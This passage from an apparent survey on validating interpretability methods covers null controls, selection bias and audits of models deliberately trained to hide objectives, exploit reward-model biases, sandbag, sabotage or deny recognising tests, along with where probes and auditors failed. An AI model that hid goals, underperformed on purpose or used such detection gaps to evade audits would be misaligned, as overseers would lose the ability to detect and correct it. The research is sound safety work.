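Researchers can also bias an analysis towards an answer without meaning to. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how psychologists came to recognise this as a cause of false findings. A dataset often allows many defensible analyses, which the statisticians Gelman and Loken called a "garden of forking paths", and some will show an effect by chance. A researcher who preregisters a study commits to one analysis before seeing the data.

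*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter in the search for circuits, the sets of connections in a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. The study tested GPT-2 small on working out who receives something in a sentence. It varied seven choices, including the search objective, the measure of success and the wording of the prompts, and took every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers contributed most and how many components took part.

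Two combinations picked at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, early layers and many components, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next, late layers and few components, came from 28.5%. A researcher who expected either answer could have found a respectable analysis to support it. With the same measure of success throughout, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Using the same random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, so repeating one analysis with new seeds would hardly have revealed the problem. The study covers only one small model and one task.

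In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) accept that researchers can always set up a task so that their favoured explanation comes out best. They ask researchers to report how they restricted the task, so that readers can treat those restrictions as assumptions rather than findings.

### The cost of choosing afterwards

For the simplest choices, we can calculate how much selection inflates a score. Suppose a classifier guesses at random on 400 questions, half of which have the answer "Yes". Its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points.

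If a classifier is only guessing and we keep whichever sign scores better, a score of 48% becomes 52%. Deviations in a bell-shaped distribution average about 0.8 standard deviations in size, which is 2 points here, so the average score rises from 50% to 52%. If we also try guessing classifiers on 32 independent layers and keep the best, the largest deviation averages about 2.35 standard deviations, or 5.9 points, which raises the average score to about 56%.

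| Test questions | Sign and layer fixed in advance | Better sign kept | Better sign and best of 32 layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| 400 | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50.4% | 51.2% |

Selection also makes a high score less surprising. On 400 questions, a random guesser reaches 55% accuracy about 3% of the time if everything is fixed in advance, but with a free choice of sign and layer, at least one of the guessers reaches it about 81% of the time.

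Neighbouring layers in a real model tend to give similar answers, so 32 layers offer fewer than 32 independent chances, and the inflation is smaller. But a random direction in a trained model can do much better than a random guesser. If one prominent feature divides the questions, a random direction may pick up that feature and get most of the answers right or most of them wrong. Keeping the better sign then adds far more than 2 points, which helps explain how Roger's random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

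Choosing the sign and layer on one set of questions and testing on another returns the random guessers to 50% accuracy. It would not similarly lower the accuracy of Roger's probes, because a sign that works on half of the questions usually works on the other half too. Separate test data corrects an inflated score, but the method is still not unsupervised because it uses labels to choose the sign and layer.

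### Null controls

Researchers can measure what chance would produce, rather than calculate it, by running the whole procedure where the thing they seek is absent. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

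They propose comparing a result with B null runs, for example on networks with random weights, and calculating

p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained model's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained model, since 1/21 is about 0.048. The researcher has to make every choice for the random networks the same way as for the trained model. If the researcher kept the best of 32 layers for the trained model but used a fixed layer for the random ones, part of the trained model's advantage would come from having 32 tries instead of one.

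What a control can show depends on what the researcher randomises:

| Randomised | What a fall in the score shows |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | The result depends on something the model learned |
| The labels used to train the model | The result depends on the relation between inputs and correct labels |
| The target the probe has to predict | The probe is not simply able to learn any target |

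Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights and labels to test saliency methods. They replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when the whole network was random, while those from Gradients and GradCAM did change. Visual inspection was a poor way to judge how much a map had changed. In the integrated gradients maps, the bird in the image remained visible after several stages, although the correlation between the old and new signed values had fallen to zero almost immediately.

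Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until their outputs matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images, which was possible only through memorisation. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, so a sensible-looking map doesn't show that a network has learned anything about digits in general.

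Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the early language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they replaced the parts of speech with random tags, giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and using the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

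| Probe | Network layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First ELMo layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | First ELMo layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second ELMo layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The more complex probe scored 0.1 points higher than the simpler one on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changes how the layers compare. Probes on the second layer are less accurate than those on the first and barely more accurate than those on an untrained network, but they have the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

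CCS has no training labels to randomise, but a researcher can break the structure it depends on, for instance by pairing each "Yes" text with the "No" text of a different question. If the loss stayed just as low, it could not be measuring consistency between opposite answers.

Null controls can overturn results that look strong compared with random guessing. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using activations from BERT, another early language model. The probes at every layer were far more accurate than guessing, but none were significantly more accurate than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Layers that don't beat the random copies may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the input words and survives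 random processing, as Heap and colleagues also found for sparse autoencoders.

A badly matched control can also mislead. In Mahale's study, random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones gave conflicting claims in 67.7% of pairs, less often than the real circuits did. This comparison unfairly favors the random circuits, because a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches all 156 components of the network and so always yields the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones conflicted in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. Stability alone is weak evidence, since the large random circuits agreed perfectly but revealed nothing about the model.

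Critics have also questioned what failing a control shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that whether a method passes depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure shows only that, for this method and task, the network's architecture is enough to produce convincing pictures. The method may still respond to the weights on other tasks.

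Control tasks have a similar weakness, because they assume that only the probe can learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after testing a probe that prompts the model to name the part of speech. The probe reached 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The model's activations identify the word, which may make even random tags easier to learn.

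### Hard cases

Some assumptions, such as negation consistency, are true of the target and also of many rivals. If a search returns a feature that is missing from random networks, it has found something about the model. But if the model had represented only common belief, the search could have returned that instead, with the same loss and nearly the same answers on ordinary questions. So by this criterion, the search found that the model has a prominent feature with opposite values for opposite answers, but the researcher added the claim that this feature is the model's knowledge. In the banana experiment, the random starting point alone decided which feature some probes found.

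A false assumption can also give useful results. The sparsity assumption fits neither the ring of weekdays nor the hierarchy of animals and dogs. The dictionary still depends on the model, but parts of it come from the assumption. For example, an "animal" entry that misses dogs isn't evidence that the model treats dogs as a special case, because assuming sparsity tends to produce that gap in any model with both an animal direction and a dog direction. Using the dictionary only to suggest hypotheses limits the harm, since the sparsity assumption can't make a bad hypothesis pass a separate test.

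The hardest case is a contrast pair that already names the concept. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues used the endings "positive" and "negative", so the two texts differ in exactly the property they wanted to find. That choice is a large part of why the search returns sentiment and not, say, the length of the review. But every review appears with both endings, so the pair doesn't show which one is right. If the model could not judge sentiment, the probe should do no better than chance. The probe's accuracy is therefore still evidence about the model's answers, even though the researcher chose the question. Researchers can build such pairs even where nobody has labels, because they can write "Yes" and "No" after a question about whether a plan would be catastrophic without knowing which is correct.

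## How can a finding be validated without ground truth?

Researchers can't look up what a model internally represents, but they can plant ground truth by training a known property into a model, then check whether a method finds it. Artificial data with known features allow a similar check, but a planted property tests the method on a real language model. The people running the method can also be kept from knowing the property, so that this knowledge doesn't influence their choices.

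Researchers can show that a method missed something only if they know it is in the model, so they often plant a behaviour that depends on a trigger, such as a name in the prompt. If the model answers correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, lack of knowledge can't explain the wrong answers.

### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of questions to make their 96 "quirky" models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". Bob's mistakes follow a fixed rule in each set. In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 24 + 31 it counts 65 as correct and 55 as wrong.

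They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random correct statement above a random incorrect one. On the hardest quarter of the questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of this gap that a method recovers is

(score − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

The 89% mentioned earlier came from a test with no change in difficulty. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored about 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap, an encouraging sign that labels on easy questions can carry over to hard ones.

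The unsupervised methods did worse. CCS and the top principal component each recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted them to Alice's easy questions. When the researchers fitted them to all the questions, as the methods' designers had intended, CCS recovered only 15% and the top principal component 36%. So methods that need no labels worked better when someone had first picked out questions with trustworthy answers. Their one advantage was that they rarely switched to predicting Bob's wrong answers, unlike supervised probes, which often did so in the later layers.

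Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them. They measured how far the outputs for each new input lay from its centre, allowing for the outputs' usual variation. The best version ranked a random hard question for Bob as more unusual than a random hard question for Alice 95% of the time.

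That result partly reflected a flaw in the test. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that every normal example contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without it. They gave each character 16 names instead of one and used different names for fitting and testing the detector. Detection then got worse or stayed the same on all but one dataset.

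In the new results, detectors still did well on most arithmetic, but on Llama 3.1 8B their average scores on the other subjects were between 0.42 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. In some cases the model had never learned to treat the two characters differently, so there was nothing to detect. But the detectors also failed on city populations and the sentiment of reviews, where the model had learned to treat them differently. A planted test can therefore overstate a detector's ability if a shortcut makes the property too easy to find, or understate it if training never planted the property.

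### Blind audits

A more realistic test hides the planted property from the investigators as well. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this objective. The training documents described about 50 of these biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it.

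A sparse autoencoder helped in that audit, but it had been trained on data that included the documents about the biases. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and used a public autoencoder trained without those documents. Among the 20 most active features at the start of the model's replies, the researchers found one that was active when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or exploited other biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they noticed this, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know it.

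*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which some of the models were benign. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. The other three did not, but two of these had odd habits intended to raise suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 hours of work to tell which models were sandbagging.

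The blue team classified one model correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from guessing. It suspected all three benign models and trusted only Cedar, which was sandbagging by imitating a weaker model. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single worked example from a test restored Cedar's full performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. But training sometimes improved benign models too, and the team finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

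After learning the answers, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, probes for sandbagging and several other techniques, some of which looked promising. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won using these techniques, because a team under time pressure can try only a few methods and settings. The same caution applies to the feature found in the replicated model.

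*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful game at Anthropic. A researcher working with an automated agent had two hours to examine three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not, and classified all five correctly. The agent's own summary and average scores identified only one saboteur. It had flagged sabotage by the others in individual conversations, but that evidence got lost among about 2,100 transcripts. This was also an easy case, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

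### Comparing auditing tools

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but automated investigators can repeat it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended this approach in *AuditBench* (2026) to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including secretly favouring Russia's interests and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents about the model, and used two kinds of training to stop the model from disclosing it.

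An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
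| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. One model argued against regulating AI whenever specific legislation came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

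Sometimes a tool revealed the right evidence but the agent could not use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might do better with the same features, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean the tool found nothing.

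The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over chat alone. A benchmark with only the easiest group would have made most of the tools look useful.

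### Models that censor themselves

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that already withhold knowledge, so the researchers did not need to plant any. Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers, because of how their Chinese developer trained them. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 test questions, collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model, and had a second model check those facts.

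They tested two Qwen3 models, and three approaches worked best at getting the facts out:

- having the model continue a plain-text document, without the usual chat format, in which an "unbiased AI" is about to answer;
- putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question;
- fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty about other subjects.

For the smaller model, ten answers to each question together revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. The training examples did not mention the censored subjects, so the model must already have had this information. The first two approaches also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No approach eliminated all false answers.

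Some methods worked for reasons other than making the model more honest. Putting unrelated chat conversations before the question helped, as did fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods interfere with the censorship, which may have been trained mainly on single questions. Why a method works matters when predicting whether it will work on a model that hides something in another way, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants the facts.

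To detect false answers, the researchers asked the censored model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it. This was almost as accurate as using the uncensored model as the judge. Asking the model directly whether it had said anything inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

The researchers also trained linear probes on pairs of identical statements, where the only difference was whether the user had asked for accurate or inaccurate information. In the smaller model, these probes did nearly as well as the model's own judgement, but in the larger one they did worse. The researchers had used labelled data, including ten censored questions, to choose the layer and the wording of the instructions, so the probes were not entirely independent of the task.

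Two techniques that had worked on planted secrets did not work here. When the model wrote the user's next message, its output was less honest than under ordinary sampling. Sparse autoencoders produced a few suggestive features, but most features responded only to particular words. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that the autoencoders helped reveal the facts. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so even this natural test covers only knowledge that is not hidden very deeply.

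### What other evidence can rule out

When researchers haven't planted the property themselves and can't look up the facts, they can still test what a claim predicts. A useful test needs inputs on which the claim and a competing explanation predict different results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the problem with lacking such inputs, using a simple game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the number and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the secret number and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

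In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, and the probe ranked a random 1 above a random 0 only 0.6% of the time, averaged over three versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked every case correctly, so the activations still contained the number. Someone who believed the first probe was a truth probe might wrongly conclude from its score that these models had learned to hide the truth. The second probe also had more training examples, and it might only have found a copy of the number from the prompt. The experiment still shows that a very low score does not mean the truth is missing from the activations.

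Researchers who retrain a probe for each prompt can mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Jayabahu also compared retrained probes with one fixed probe across 14 versions of the instructions. On conversations with rivals, the retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation, while the fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

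Agreement between methods helps validate a finding if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two methods each answer 90% of yes-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 81/82, or about 99%, of the time. If they always make the same errors, an answer they agree on is still right only 90% of the time.

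Methods that look very different can share most of their weaknesses. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99, across datasets and layers, between the performance of a detector based on raw activations and one based on sparse autoencoder features. The correlation with a detector based on how much parts of the network affected the answer was only 0.60. So agreement between a probe and a sparse autoencoder feature may be little more than one piece of evidence. Comparing the finding with the model's behaviour or its training data would be more informative.

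Interventions can show that a direction affects what a model does, but not what the direction represents. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty often made them falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Treating the confessions as proof that the direction represented honesty would have led to wrong conclusions about both the direction and the model.

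The direction that detects a property best can have less effect on the model's answers than a less accurate one. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Gemma was instructed to deceive rivals, and the secret number was 1. Adding various amounts of the accurate probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while the ally-only direction moved it between 16% and 93%. When the number was 0, adding the accurate probe's direction never produced a truthful answer. The direction may just have made the model more likely to say "1", which is true only when the number is 1. A fair test has to include cases where the direction's claimed meaning and a simple preference for one output predict different results.

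Recording predictions in advance protects against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. In the blind audits, investigators had to state how likely each model was to be misbehaving before they learned the answer, so the blue team's mistaken confidence in Cedar was informative. The earlier search for mistranslated examples in Claude's training data also tested a prediction, because the natural language autoencoder's output had suggested where to look before anyone found them. But a rival explanation that makes the same prediction will also pass the test.

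### From planted properties to real ones

A method that finds planted properties will find real ones only if models represent both in similar ways, and they may not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al.) notes that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. A tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find.

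Planted behaviour could also be harder to detect than real behaviour. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models were trained directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that arrived at sandbagging through reasoning might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt when someone tried to bring out its abilities. We therefore can't treat success rates on planted models as an upper or lower limit for real ones.

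A model might also represent what it hides differently from what it says openly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. But they did poorly on sycophantic lies and on statements made after the user had asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, when the true answer is no longer the one the user expects. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so the information was available. But the researchers needed labelled examples of each kind to find it, and there are none for a form of deception that hasn't been discovered.

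### Testing a "this is a test" direction

Suppose an unsupervised search finds a direction with high readings on safety tests, and a researcher names it "the model believes this is a test". Safety tests also tend to have artificial wording and may resemble benchmarks the model has seen before, so either of these could explain the high readings instead. The table shows prompts for which the three explanations predict different readings.

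| Prompt | Belief in a test | Artificial wording | Familiar benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy request with clear signs of a real user | Low | High | Low |
| Natural request with a file name that reveals a test | High | Low | Low |
| Student asks for help with a well-known benchmark question | Low | Low | High |

A researcher could test the claim in seven steps:

1. **Fix the measurement.** Record the direction, its sign, the layer, the token and the threshold for a high reading, then apply them to new tests and new ordinary conversations. These should include tests that the model has openly identified as tests. If the readings do not separate these from ordinary conversations, the claim fails.
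2. **Run null controls.** Repeat the whole search on copies of the model with random weights, and train a simple classifier on the words alone. If the random copies give equally good results, the direction is no evidence of anything the model learned. If the word classifier does equally well, the separation so far is no evidence of a belief.
3. **Separate the rivals.** Write many prompts of each kind in the table, with several different clues in each group so that no single word gives the answer away. If the readings follow the wording or the benchmark instead of the evidence of a test, the name is wrong. The second row is the most useful, because a suspicious model might doubt that the apparent user in the other two is real.
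4. **Plant the belief.** Train some copies of the model on documents saying that certain made-up project names occur only in tests, and train others on documents that give the same names an unrelated meaning. First check, by asking them, that the copies have learned this. Someone who doesn't know which copies are which then applies the fixed direction. The claim fails if the names do not raise the reading in the first group, or raise it just as much in the second. Some copies should also learn to deny that they recognise tests. If the direction works only on copies that admit it, it can't support conclusions about a model that hides its suspicion.
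5. **Compare with a different source of evidence.** In separate copies of each conversation, ask the model how likely it is that someone is testing it, or look for suspicion in its written reasoning. Another probe on the same activations would add little. If these answers are unrelated to the readings even when the model has no reason to hide its view, the direction probably measures something else. If they disagree only when the model might benefit from hiding its suspicion, the claim survives but has no support from this step.
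6. **Intervene.** Subtract the direction during tests and compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour in closely matched real conversations. The claim predicts that the two become more alike, including on tasks where recognising a test makes the model less cautious. Random directions and a direction for artificial wording should not have the same effect. If subtraction merely makes every answer more harmful, it may have weakened the model's refusals. If it changes nothing even at strengths that clearly alter the activations, there is no evidence that the model acts on this direction, and "believes" should give way to a weaker description such as "responds to signs of a test".
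7. **Predict new cases.** Before running a new set of evaluations, record which ones should have high readings and where the model should behave differently from ordinary use. If the differences in behaviour turn out to be just as large where the readings are low, the direction can't tell an auditor which test results to distrust.
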